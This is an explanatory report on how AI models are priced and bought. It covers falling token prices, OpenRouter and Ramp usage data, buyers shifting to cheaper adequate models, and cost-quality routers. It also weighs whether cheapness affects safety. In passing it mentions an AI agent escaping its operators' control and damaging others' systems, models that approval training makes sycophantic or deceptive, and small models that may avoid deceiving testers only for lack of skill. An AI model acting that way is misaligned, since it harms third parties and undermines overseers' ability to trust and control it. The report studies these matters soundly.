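# Market selection for cheap, adequate AI models and its effect on safety

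## How AI models are sold and why cheapness could affect safety

Companies that train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, sell access to them, often by volume of text. Buyers can choose among hundreds of models, whose prices differ as much as a hundredfold even within one company's catalogue. For many jobs several of those models would do, so a buyer may well choose a cheap one over the best. If enough buyers do this, safety could suffer in two ways. Their purchases determine which models handle most requests, and therefore which behaviour is most common. They also determine whether a company that spends money on preventing harm earns it back.

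### Who sells what

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain in which some firms fill more than one role. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the models. Hosting companies run the trained models to answer requests, which is called inference. They include the big cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as well as specialists such as Together AI and Groq. Marketplaces give customers access to many models in one place. A customer of OpenRouter, the leading marketplace, connects its software once and can then use hundreds of models, for a fee of 5.5 percent on prepaid credit. Business buyers build a model into a product or an internal system, and their own customers may never learn which model answered them.

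Sellers charge by the token, a unit of text equal to roughly three quarters of an English word, and quote prices per million tokens. They set separate prices for the tokens a customer sends and the tokens the model writes. Written tokens cost more because the model produces them one after another. Some models also write out intermediate reasoning, which the customer pays for too, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive per job if it reasons at length.

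Not everyone pays by the token. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, counts personal subscriptions and business seats alongside metered use. A flat fee shifts the incentive to use a cheaper model from the user to the developer, who pays for the computing and keeps the savings.

Frontier models are the most capable ones on sale at a given time. Mid-tier models are cheaper and usually faster, and often come from the same developer. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list of November 2026 lists the frontier model GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million written, and the mid-tier GPT-6.2 Sol at a quarter of those prices. Developers also steer customers toward cheaper models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes that model as the company's most capable for technical work but recommends the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most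 everyday coding and office tasks.

Anyone with the hardware can run or alter an open-weight model, whatever its quality, because the developer publishes its parameters. Demirer and colleagues note that more than twenty hosts may offer the same open-weight model and compete on price, while a closed model's developer can keep its price higher and steadier. Other firms can retrain an open-weight model for a narrow job. They can also use distillation, training a smaller or cheaper model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one.

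### When the cheaper model is the right purchase

A buyer doesn't want tokens; it wants finished work. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, turn this into a formula. If one attempt at a problem costs *C* on average and succeeds with probability *R*, a buyer who keeps trying will need 1/*R* attempts on average, so a correct answer costs

*C* / *R*.

Suppose a support desk is choosing between two models at the Astra and Sol prices above. If each ticket takes 10,000 tokens of input (the customer's message, the account history, the help pages) and 1,000 tokens of reply, an attempt costs 12 cents on the frontier model and 3 cents on the mid-tier one. If the frontier model solves 72 percent of tickets and the mid-tier model 70 percent, each solved ticket costs about 17 cents with the frontier model and about 4 cents with the mid-tier one, which gives the desk a strong reason to choose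 the cheaper model.

That sum leaves something out, though. A support desk can't keep retrying on an annoyed customer, so a failed ticket goes to an employee. If the employee costs *h* per ticket, the average cost of handling a ticket becomes

*C* + (1 − *R*)*h*.

The frontier model costs 9 cents more per ticket and saves 2 percent of *h*, so the two models cost the same overall when *h* is $4.50. If *h* is higher, the frontier model is the better buy even at four times the token price; otherwise, the mid-tier model is. A thrifty buyer therefore chooses the cheap model only when the better model's extra successes are few or a failure costs little to repair. Here, a model is adequate if it meets the buyer's requirement for the task, even if a better one exists.

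Gaps this small do occur. Intercom, a customer-service software company, replaced the Anthropic model in its support agent, Fin, with its own small model, Apex. According to company figures given to VentureBeat, Apex resolves 73.1 percent of issues without human help, compared with 71.1 percent for two leading models of the time and 69.6 percent for a mid-tier one. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* argues that the big laboratories are "over-serving the market for specific use cases", with more general intelligence than customer service needs. If Intercom's figures for its own product are right, narrow training made the cheap model better at the one thing the buyer measured, which is a little different from the buyer settling for a model that was good enough.

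### Whose harm enters the sum

A support desk counts resolved tickets, but a model can resolve a ticket and still do damage. Who bears that damage matters a great deal.

Some of it lands on the buyer. A wrong answer leads to a refund, or a leak of customer data leads to a fine and lost business. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses the example of travel agencies whose chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and models such accidents as a cost to the agency. The support desk's sum then gains a term *A*, the expected cost of accidents to the desk itself:

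*C* + (1 − *R*)*h* + *A*.

A buyer who can estimate *A* has a selfish reason to pay for a safer model. Tsoy analyzes only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks.

Other harm falls on people who took no part in the purchase. For example, a fraudster can use the same model to write scam messages, or an AI agent can escape its operators' control and damage someone else's systems. The support desk's calculation leaves out these harms. Leaked data falls between the two kinds of harm, because the customer suffers the leak and the desk pays only as much as the law or concern for its reputation makes it pay.

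Externalities, which are costs that fall on neither buyer nor seller, are the first of two standard reasons to expect a market to spend too little on safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, apply the idea to AI, arguing that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their example is AI-generated intimate imagery, whose victims bear costs that the price of the software doesn't include. Liability law could in principle move such costs into *A*, but responsibility is spread across developers, application builders and users, and it is unclear how well existing law handles this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that the race for market dominance and young companies' fear of failure reinforce each other, leading companies to take less care than is efficient to prevent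 rare, very large harms. It considers compulsory insurance as a remedy.

The other standard reason is that buyers can't see the quality they are paying for. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) sets up an experiment on this "market for lemons", in which bad AI systems pass for good ones and every system therefore sells at one price. In a made-up example, a good system is worth 10 to the buyer, a bad one is worth −10, and four in five systems are good. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. A careful seller whose costs are 7 then leaves the market, although buyers would have paid 7 for a system they knew to be good. This lowers the share of good systems and therefore the price buyers will pay, which may drive out the next most careful seller.

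The support desk can check a language model's accuracy on a routine task fairly easily by running a trial, but much else about the model's quality is harder to check. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers retrained models to sound warm. The warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same as the originals on standard benchmarks. Rare failures are even harder to detect. If one model leaks private data in one conversation in 10,000 and another in one in 100,000, a trial of 500 tickets will almost certainly show no leak from either.

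Buyers sometimes can't be sure which model they are getting, because they see only the outputs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines hosts that advertise one model and serve another, or serve a compressed copy whose parameters they have rounded to save computing. Audits can help detect this. In a test on a very small open-weight model, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimated that about 72 queries would expose a host that used a heavily rounded copy for one request in ten. That estimate was for a well-chosen prompt, and with a poorly chosen one, differences that would reveal the copy were no more common than false alarms.

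The two market failures need different remedies. Full disclosure would fix the market for lemons, because buyers would then pay more for the better system. It would do little about externalities, because a company that knew exactly how useful its support-desk model was to fraudsters would still have no financial reason to choose a different one.

### The argument in four links

The worry about cheap models runs together several claims that are better kept apart.

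1. Buyers favour cheap, adequate models, strongly enough that such models do a large share of the work.
2. Cheap models differ from costlier ones in disposition, meaning a stable tendency in behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests, flattering the user, deceiving or admitting uncertainty.
3. Wide use and copying spread those dispositions, to more people and into later models.
4. Safeguards (safety training, filters on requests, monitoring of use) cost money that buyers do not repay.

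Any of these links can fail even if the others hold. The first fails where mistakes are expensive, as the support desk calculation shows, and safety may matter most in those cases.

There is no good reason to assume that a cheaper model is less safe. A mid-tier model may come from the same developer as the frontier model and go through much the same safety training. A weaker model can also be the safer one to ask. Anthropic automatically redirects many of the Fable 5.2 queries flagged by its cybersecurity and biology safeguards to less capable models, because in those areas the danger comes from what the stronger model can do. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, separate dispositions from capabilities for this kind of reason. They also warn that the two are not fully independent, since an agent might become more deceptive only once it can deceive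 reliably. If a small model never deceives its testers, that may be because it is bad at deceiving.

The third link requires more than popularity, because even a model that answers billions of requests influences its successors only if somebody trains on its outputs, modifies its parameters or reuses its recipe. The fourth link could hold even if the other three did not. Two frontier developers whose customers ignored price could still race each other to release, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a model for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

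### Three levels of selection

Hammond and colleagues define selection pressures as forces that shape which characteristics of a system thrive and which are discarded. They distinguish training, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters toward a target, from the later choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, ban or copy. They also separate competition from selection, since firms can compete fiercely without anything adapting. In the market for models, selection can happen at three levels.

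Buyers select models on price, speed and whatever quality they measure. This selection can happen quickly because a marketplace customer can switch models without rebuilding its software. A disposition that buyers never examine can still spread if it is a correlated trait, meaning one linked to something they do select. For example, if making a model smaller and cheaper also weakened its refusals, buyers who cared only about price would spread weak refusals without wanting them.

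Selection among developers also works through revenue, but more slowly and less directly. A customer who moves from GPT-6.2 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol still pays OpenAI. A large shift toward cheap models could therefore leave the ranking of developers unchanged, though each would have less income to fund safety work unless higher volume made up the difference. Investors weaken this selection further. By Peterson's figures, OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 was about 35 times its annualised sales, so for now expectations of future income may do as much as present customers to keep a developer in business.

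Before any customer sees a price, a developer's staff try many training variants and keep the ones that score well on the company's chosen measures. Bengio and colleagues warn that optimising too much for human approval can make a model sycophantic or deceptive. Developers and customers may also select for different traits. Users who rate answers during training may reward flattery, while a support desk that pays for resolved tickets may drop a model that flatters.

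### Which evidence bears on which link

Price lists, token counts and spending records are evidence about the first link. They show what customers bought but not why, and marketplace customers may not resemble large companies with direct contracts. Studies of routers, the software that picks a model for each request, are also relevant because a router can choose a cheap model thousands of times an hour without a person making each decision.

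Laboratory comparisons of cheap and costly models test the second link, at least for behaviour that researchers can provoke in a laboratory. Distillation experiments provide evidence on both the second and third links, because they show which tendencies a student model acquires from its teacher. Simulations can show which traits would spread under assumed rules, but not whether the market follows those rules.

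Assessing the fourth link requires knowing what safeguards cost and what buyers will pay for them. Engineering measurements show the cost, while surveys and experiments with users give some idea of what buyers will pay. The surveys and experiments also show what developers would be selecting for if they trained on users' approval. Researchers then use economic models to calculate whether safety spending is profitable under stated assumptions about competition and liability. Developers' conduct is the most direct evidence of what happens when safety and revenue conflict, but there are few cases, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies themselves.

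## What price, usage and spending records show

As prices fell, buyers who wanted only the cheapest adequate model would pay less each year for the same capability, while buyers who always wanted the best would keep paying frontier prices and get more capability. The records contain evidence of both. In 2025 buyers mostly used falling prices to move to more capable models, though seldom to the frontier. In 2026 the average price they paid fell by about half, partly because they moved to cheaper models and partly because sellers cut prices.

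Most of the detailed evidence comes from OpenRouter, which publishes how many tokens each model on its marketplace handles. Evidence about established companies comes mainly from Ramp, a firm that manages company spending and can see what its American customers pay for AI.

### How fast prices have fallen

Demirer and colleagues gathered OpenRouter's posted prices from July 2023 and its daily usage counts from January 2025. They checked several findings against records of business customers on Microsoft's Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025. They compared models using the Intelligence Index, a single score that the testing company Artificial Analysis computes from eight benchmarks. The index covers about half of the models on OpenRouter, but those models account for 87 percent of the tokens. The lowest price of a model that scored about as well on the index as GPT-4, the leading model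 of 2023, fell roughly a thousandfold in two years.

Other estimates are lower, mainly because they hold something else constant. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of OpenAI's o3, which in early 2025 could score 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Within 18 months, the budget model GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for a small fraction of the price.

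*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. At those rates, a mid-tier model becomes about 20 percent more expensive each year relative to an economy model, so choosing the economy model saves a growing share of the mid-tier price.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collects 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and measures the price trend for the same model from month to month, for a constant level of capability, and for a completed task. The table converts these estimates to yearly rates.

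| What stays constant | Source | Approximate fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of GPT-4, cheapest model | Demirer and colleagues | 97% |
| A benchmark score, cheapest route | Roodman | 92% |
| Capability, posted prices generally | Zhu | 52% |
| Economy tier | Du | 47% |
| Mid-tier | Du | 36% |
| The individual model | Zhu | 10% |
| A completed task | Zhu | none recently |

Buyers save a lot by switching models and very little by staying with one, so a customer with a fixed requirement has had a strong reason to switch every few months.

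Zhu attributes the lack of a fall in the price of a completed task to reasoning models, which increased the number of tokens per task faster than token prices fell. This can be consistent with Roodman's 92 percent figure, because Roodman follows a buyer who always finds the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, whereas a buyer who moves to each new reasoning model may pay as much per task as before. Zhu's capability-adjusted figure is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it moved the yearly index by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the size of the estimate.

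### How buyers used the savings in 2025

The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid barely changed during 2025. Demirer and colleagues put it at about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Over the same year, the median Intelligence Index score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. The 2026 journal version of the study, which asator quotes at length in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, describes firms as "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall".

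That is a fair reading, but the median could also have risen without anyone upgrading. Programmers use the most capable models of any group on OpenRouter, and by late 2025 programming made up nearly half of its tokens. If that share grew over the year, that growth alone would have raised the median.

Even so, nine in ten tokens in December 2025 came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, while the best available model scored above 0.7. Demirer and colleagues conclude that for many uses the extra capability of a frontier model doesn't appear to justify its price. Requirements also varied by task. The average score of the models in use was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. One would expect this pattern if buyers look for an adequate model and their standard of adequacy can rise when better models become affordable.

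Buyers for whom mistakes are expensive ought to pay for better models, but prices by task only partly fit that expectation. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that users paid more than the median of $0.73 per million tokens for health and finance work. Legal work was cheap in both studies, however. Demirer and colleagues found an average price of $0.16 per million tokens sent for legal requests, slightly below translation and far below the $1.40 for search engine optimisation. The legal category is loose, and Aubakirova and colleagues found that 43 percent of it was miscellaneous questions about government, so the low price doesn't prove that law firms were economising on advice. Still, it is a reason not to assume that sensitive subjects automatically go to the best models.

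The Azure records suggest that few firms were matching models to tasks. By mid-2025, more than half of the firms used only one model in a given month. Most of those that used several sent over 90 percent of their tokens to one model, and Demirer and colleagues interpret the use of the others as experimentation. Software that automatically divides requests among models would change this.

Cheap models sometimes added to total usage instead of replacing expensive ones. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, a fast, cheap model well short of the frontier, total usage grew by about as much as the new model handled. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same month, by contrast, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model grew, and use of rival models fell little. Demirer and colleagues compared only the 20 days before and after each release, so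 other events may have contributed. If the pattern is general, cheap models spread largely because people use them for tasks they hadn't previously given to any model.

### The cheap models that buyers passed over

Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and found that an open-weight model cost 87 to 90 percent less than a closed one with the same score. Yet their summary says open-weight models handled less than 30 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. Their monthly figures are higher than that for part of 2025. The share rose from about 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December as programmers took up Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed model from xAI.

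Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied the same marketplace and found that closed models took 80 percent of tokens on average, at about six times the price of open ones. The closed models' performance advantage on benchmarks was only about 10 percent, and open models usually made up a given gap within three to six months.

Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where buyers chose a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. Moving all of that usage to the better open model would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent. Extrapolating to the whole market gives a saving of about $24.8 billion for 2025, but this figure is rough because OpenRouter handled just under 1 percent of the market.

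This fits poorly with the claim that buyers favour cheap, adequate models. It may mean that many buyers don't compare prices closely, or that switching costs them more than it saves. But Nagle and Yue call these choices worse only on the two things they measured. A company might avoid a Chinese model because of where its developer is based, or stay with a closed one because its failures are familiar. A model that beats a rival on benchmarks can still be inadequate for a buyer who cares about something else.

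Aubakirova and colleagues estimated from OpenRouter's internal records of more than 100 trillion tokens that the open-weight share was about a third by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13 percent of weekly volume over the year and reached nearly 30 percent in some weeks. Much of the open-weight use was roleplay and storytelling rather than office work. The three estimates of the open-weight share differ partly because the share changed so much during the year.

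Customers in this study rarely used the weakest models, however cheap, or the most expensive ones, which is why "cheap" and "adequate" have to be considered together. Two of the most popular models on the platform were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cost about $1.96 per million tokens, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.15. Claude had roughly one and a half times Gemini's usage. Gemini, in turn, had several thousand times the usage of Qwen 2 7B, a small open-weight model that cost only $0.05. GPT-5 Pro cost about $35 and had little more usage than Qwen.

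Users were less loyal to the cheap models they chose. About 40 percent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it five months later. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no comparably loyal group. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this to its being merely good enough when it launched, and not the first model to solve a hard problem. A cheap model can therefore gain a large share of use quickly and lose it just as quickly to the next one.

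### How strongly buyers respond to price

Economists measure buyers' response to price changes as price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. The effect of price is hard to isolate because better models cost more and also attract more users.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the effect of price by comparing hosts of the same open-weight model. If two companies run identical parameters and one lowers its price, any customers it gains are probably responding to the price. They estimated an elasticity of 1.11, with an uncertainty range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. At 1.11, a host that cut its price by 10 percent would sell about 12 percent more tokens and take in almost the same revenue. Some of that response is automatic, because OpenRouter's software picks a host, partly by price, for customers who don't name one.

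A price elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low for hosts selling nominally the same model, and suggests that speed, reliability or habit keeps customers from switching. Demirer and colleagues infer that demand for AI as a whole responds even less to price in the short run, since a customer who leaves one host usually goes to another rather than giving up AI. They allow that firms may respond much more over several years.

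Aubakirova and colleagues report a far smaller response, in which a 10 percent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. They conclude that demand is relatively insensitive to price. But they compared different models with one another, so the popularity of good, expensive models makes demand look less sensitive to price. Demirer and colleagues found the same distortion in their own data, where their estimate rose from 0.55 to 1.08 once they allowed for differences between models.

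What matters most for the argument about cheap models is how many customers leave a frontier model when the price gap between it and a mid-tier one widens, and none of these figures measures that. The best available evidence comes from 2026, when prices fell much faster than before.

### OpenRouter's move to cheap models in 2026

In August 2026, six models accounted for 80 percent of OpenRouter's volume, according to the investor Tunguz. They delivered about 77 percent of the frontier's performance, as measured by Artificial Analysis, at an average price of $0.50 per million tokens. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, cost $20 per million tokens, 40 times as much.

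Usage then became even more concentrated on cheap models. *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* (宋, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on OpenRouter's rankings, put total volume at 252 trillion tokens for the week ending November 29, well over twice what Demirer and colleagues reported for most of 2025. One inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, handled 100 trillion tokens. Tencent's Hy4 Flash came second with 26.6 trillion. Hy4 Flash costs 0.5 yuan per million tokens sent and 2 yuan per million written (about 7 and 28 US cents), less than a hundredth of the price of GPT-6.2 Astra.

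The report's headline claim that Chinese models had 11.9 times the usage of American ones, 166 trillion tokens against 14 trillion, covers only the nine models on OpenRouter's leaderboard. Models further down accounted for another 72 trillion tokens, which the report doesn't break down by country. Chinese models still had at least about two thirds of the total. These shares can change a lot in a week. A week earlier, Chinese models' share on the same leaderboard was 111 of 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight* (2026). By December 7, weekly use of the leading DeepSeek model had dropped to 77.8 trillion tokens, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

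Some of this usage is free. The free version of an Nvidia model, for example, was on the leaderboard until the week of the Chinese report. Figures for paid use are therefore more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares the weeks of January 5 and November 16. Paid tokens rose 44-fold, spending rose 7.6-fold and the average price fell 83 percent. The article also reports that price elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. If that measure is just growth in use divided by the fall in price, it includes growth that cheaper tokens did not cause, such as new customers joining the platform.

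EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that paid use rose 79 percent between October and November, while the average price fell 39 percent and spending rose 8 percent. The figures are consistent, since 1.79 × 0.61 is about 1.09, but the article names neither the index nor its publisher. It highlights Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, the two models that led OpenRouter at the end of November, so the numbers probably describe OpenRouter or something very similar. They are not a reliable measure of what companies in general were paying.

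### What American companies paid

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) tracks the effective price of AI, meaning what businesses actually paid per million tokens. This price fell 41 percent, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. The report also tracks the share of tokens used on frontier models, which then included Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That share fell from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in early September, but it was still higher than at the start of July.

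Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that frontier models accounted for 69.5 percent of businesses' spending in October, up from 67.7 percent. This suggests that companies were not abandoning frontier models, despite the two falls.

Both can be true because frontier tokens cost more. If frontier models handle a fraction *f* of tokens and each of their tokens costs *r* times as much as a token from another model, their share of spending is

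*fr* / (*fr* + 1 − *f*).

With *f* at 45 percent, a spending share of 67.7 percent implies that frontier tokens cost about 2.6 times as much as other tokens on average. This figure is approximate because the two shares cover slightly different periods and the October group also includes Astra, from the newer GPT-6 line.

The formula also shows how the frontier's shares of tokens and spending can move in opposite directions. Suppose sellers cut the price of their cheaper models by a quarter, so that *r* rises from 2.6 to about 3.5, while the frontier share of tokens slips from 45 to 42 percent. The frontier share of spending then rises from 68 to about 72 percent because the other models have become cheaper, even though no company has bought more from the frontier. Nagle and Yue's figures show the same effect of price on a larger scale, since closed models with 80 percent of tokens at six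 times the price account for about 96 percent of the revenue.

Token share is the better guide to which model's behaviour people encounter most often, while spending share is the better guide to which models' revenue funds a developer's safety work.

### Switching or price cuts

The average price can fall because customers move to cheaper models or because the models they already use get cheaper. Ramp's numbers allow a rough separation for late summer. If frontier tokens cost *P* and others cost *Q*, the average price is

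*fP* + (1 − *f*)*Q*.

Switching away from frontier models lowers the average token price most when the other tokens are free. The average is then proportional to the frontier share, *f*, so a move from 53 to 45 percent lowers it by 8/53, or about 15 percent. If frontier tokens cost 2.6 times as much as others, which is closer to what companies paid, the same move lowers the average by only about 7 percent.

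Prices fell much further than that in roughly the same weeks. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that from August 1 to early September, effective prices fell 38 percent to $0.48 for OpenAI and 22 percent to $0.90 for Anthropic. The move away from frontier models can therefore explain only a small part of the fall.

The same reasoning can't be applied to the whole 41 percent fall, because the fall began in March and the data on frontier shares cover only part of the summer. But even if the other models were free, the frontier share in March would have to have been at least 76 percent for switching between the two groups to explain the whole fall.

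Much of the rest came from price cuts. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent after its launch, making it cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models, and Anthropic announced cuts in August. This was a change from 2025, when Demirer and colleagues found that closed models usually kept their launch price for as long as they were sold. Earlier exceptions listed by the data company YipitData include a 67 percent cut for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and a 50 percent cut in the price of input tokens for GPT-4o in August 2024.

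Another part came from caching. An AI agent on a long job repeatedly sends the model much of the same text, and sellers charge far less for text the model has already processed. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, cites OpenRouter's chief operating officer on this point. Greater use of agents can therefore lower the average price even if nobody switches models and no seller changes its prices.

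Phillips also compares Ramp's index with one from Silicon Data, which covers a wider range of models and gives more weight to those used more. Silicon Data's index fell 54 percent between late May and October, from $2.07 to below $1. Ramp's, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, fell 48 percent from its peak in late February. (Phillips gives that peak as $1.22, so Ramp had presumably revised its figures since September.) The periods differ, but the similar fall in Ramp's index, which includes no open-weight models, suggests that American companies could nearly halve the average price they paid without leaving the two leading developers. By Kharazian's figures, the average then dropped another 21 percent in about a month that autumn, while total AI spending rose 1.65 percent in October.

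### Which companies traded down, and how far

Companies' own accounts probably give the clearest cases of buyers deciding that an adequate model is enough. Businesses told Ramp that they now give employees a standard model by default, which reduces their use of frontier models, because the standard models perform well and cost less. Ramp's economist told Roytburg that companies were increasingly using two mid-tier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet.

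Other reports of companies trying to spend less on AI are weaker evidence. Roytburg also reports that Amazon and Meta closed internal leaderboards that ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and that Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Closing a leaderboard discourages waste but doesn't move anyone to a cheaper model. Microsoft sells its own programming assistant, so it may have had reasons besides price for cancelling.

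Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* describes Claude Fable 5 as the best-performing model on the market in the summer of 2026 and also the most expensive, at roughly twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Over about a month, Fable accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of what they spent there. Sol accounted for 25 percent of OpenAI's tokens but, oddly, only 23 percent of its revenue, so the average Sol token cost slightly less than the average token from OpenAI's other models. Caching may be the reason, if customers used Sol mostly for long programming sessions. The sample behind these figures leans toward technology companies, so Ramp suspects that typical businesses used Fable even less.

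However, companies pay Anthropic more. Its effective price was nearly double OpenAI's throughout the year to September, yet more businesses bought from it. In October, 44.8 percent of Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 40.6 percent from OpenAI. Ramp's economist told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power", though less than before, because OpenAI was gaining token usage through lower prices. The averages don't show whether customers pay Anthropic more for comparable models or choose larger models when they buy from it. Either way, many buyers are not choosing the cheapest supplier.

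A small group of companies largely determines these figures. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. The median company in that 1 percent cut its AI spending by nearly 10 percent in August, to about $7,200 per employee per month, but spent $10,200 by October. The median business overall spent $16.32. Most companies therefore have little to gain by shopping around, and those that could save substantial amounts are mainly in technology and finance.

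Customer support's share of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department grew from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, when engineering teams accounted for 72 percent. Kharazian expects support departments to rely on cheaper and faster models, as the support desk in the earlier example would if failed tickets were inexpensive to fix. If such uses keep growing, frontier models' share of tokens could fall even if no programmer switches to a cheaper model.

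### Why OpenRouter and Ramp disagree about open-weight models

Chinese models handled at least two thirds of all tokens on OpenRouter in late November. In August, only 3.6 percent of Ramp's business customers used open-weight or Chinese models, or 6.4 percent of those that paid for AI. Even these figures may be too high, because Ramp counts companies that pay for a platform offering many models, and some of them use only its closed models.

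These figures conflict less than they seem to, because Ramp counts companies while OpenRouter counts tokens. One start-up running agents all day can use more tokens than thousands of ordinary firms. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that businesses using such platforms in June spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times the median among businesses that paid for AI. Of these heavy users, 96.4 percent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Their spending had risen 21 percent in a month, so they appear to have added cheap models to what they already bought. That fits what happened a year earlier, when the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash brought new usage and took little from its rivals.

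The two sources also cover different customers. OpenRouter's are disproportionately young companies and app developers, and more than half of its usage in 2025 came from outside the United States. YipitData found that these customers moved to cheaper models much faster than other groups of buyers. Large companies tend to buy directly from model developers or through a cloud provider, and OpenRouter's counts exclude those purchases. The Azure data include some of them, but end in June 2025 and cover only the models Microsoft offered, which at the time were mostly OpenAI's.

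Ramp's data cover only businesses in the United States that use its services. The data can miss open-weight models that a company runs on its own computers or rents through an existing cloud account. They also don't show which models are built into other software, so a firm that subscribes to a support tool built on a small open-weight model is recorded as buying software.

The amount of usage in these gaps is uncertain. The investment firm Activant Capital estimates that OpenRouter handles 5 to 10 percent of the world's token volume. It also cites a claim by Fireworks, which mainly hosts open-weight models, that it processes 25 trillion tokens a day, about nine times OpenRouter's volume at the time. These figures are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Fireworks alone handles 45 to 90 percent of all tokens. But if the Fireworks figure is even roughly right, open-weight models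 get a lot of use that neither OpenRouter nor Ramp records.

Nagle and Yue explicitly exclude chatbot subscribers from the token counts, along with models that customers have retrained for their own use. Subscribers pay the same flat fee whichever model answers, so their purchase records could not show how often the developer used a cheaper one.

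## How routers send requests to cheaper models

Large businesses now use routers to find "the cheapest model that clears the quality bar" for each job, according to The Next Web's *The AI race has quietly stopped being about who has the biggest* (2026). In the notation of the support desk example, where *C* is the cost of an attempt and *R* its chance of success, the router's operator wants to

minimise average *C*, subject to average *R* ≥ *Q*,

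where *Q* is the lowest quality the operator will accept. Routers pursue this goal either by predicting which model will do well before any of them answers, or by trying a cheap model and checking its answer.

### Predicting before the answer

RouteLLM, a 2024 system that many later studies use as a reference point, sends each request to either a strong model or a weak one. A small classifier scores the request from 0 to 1, estimating how likely the strong model's answer is to beat the weak model's. If the score reaches a threshold, the strong model answers; otherwise the weak one does. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) describes the training data as 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers, and 120,000 synthetic comparisons.

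With more than two models, a router can predict *R* and *C* for each and choose the one with the highest

*R* − λ*C*,

where λ sets how heavily cost counts. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, note that this rule gives the best average accuracy for a given budget if the predictions are accurate.

The support desk can calculate λ from *h*, the cost of having an employee handle a ticket when the model fails. It wants to minimise *C* + (1 − *R*)*h*, which is the same as maximising *R* − *C*/*h*, so λ is 1/*h*. The frontier model costs 9 cents more per ticket than the mid-tier one. If *h* is $2, the router should use the frontier model only for tickets where it improves the chance of success by at least 4.5 percentage points. If *h* is $9, the threshold is one point. Raising the quality floor, like raising *h*, lowers the threshold and sends more requests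 to the expensive model.

Small changes in a router's threshold can greatly change how many requests go to the strong model. When Kassem and colleagues raised RouteLLM's threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, the share of maths questions sent to the strong model fell from 100 percent to zero.

### Checking after the answer

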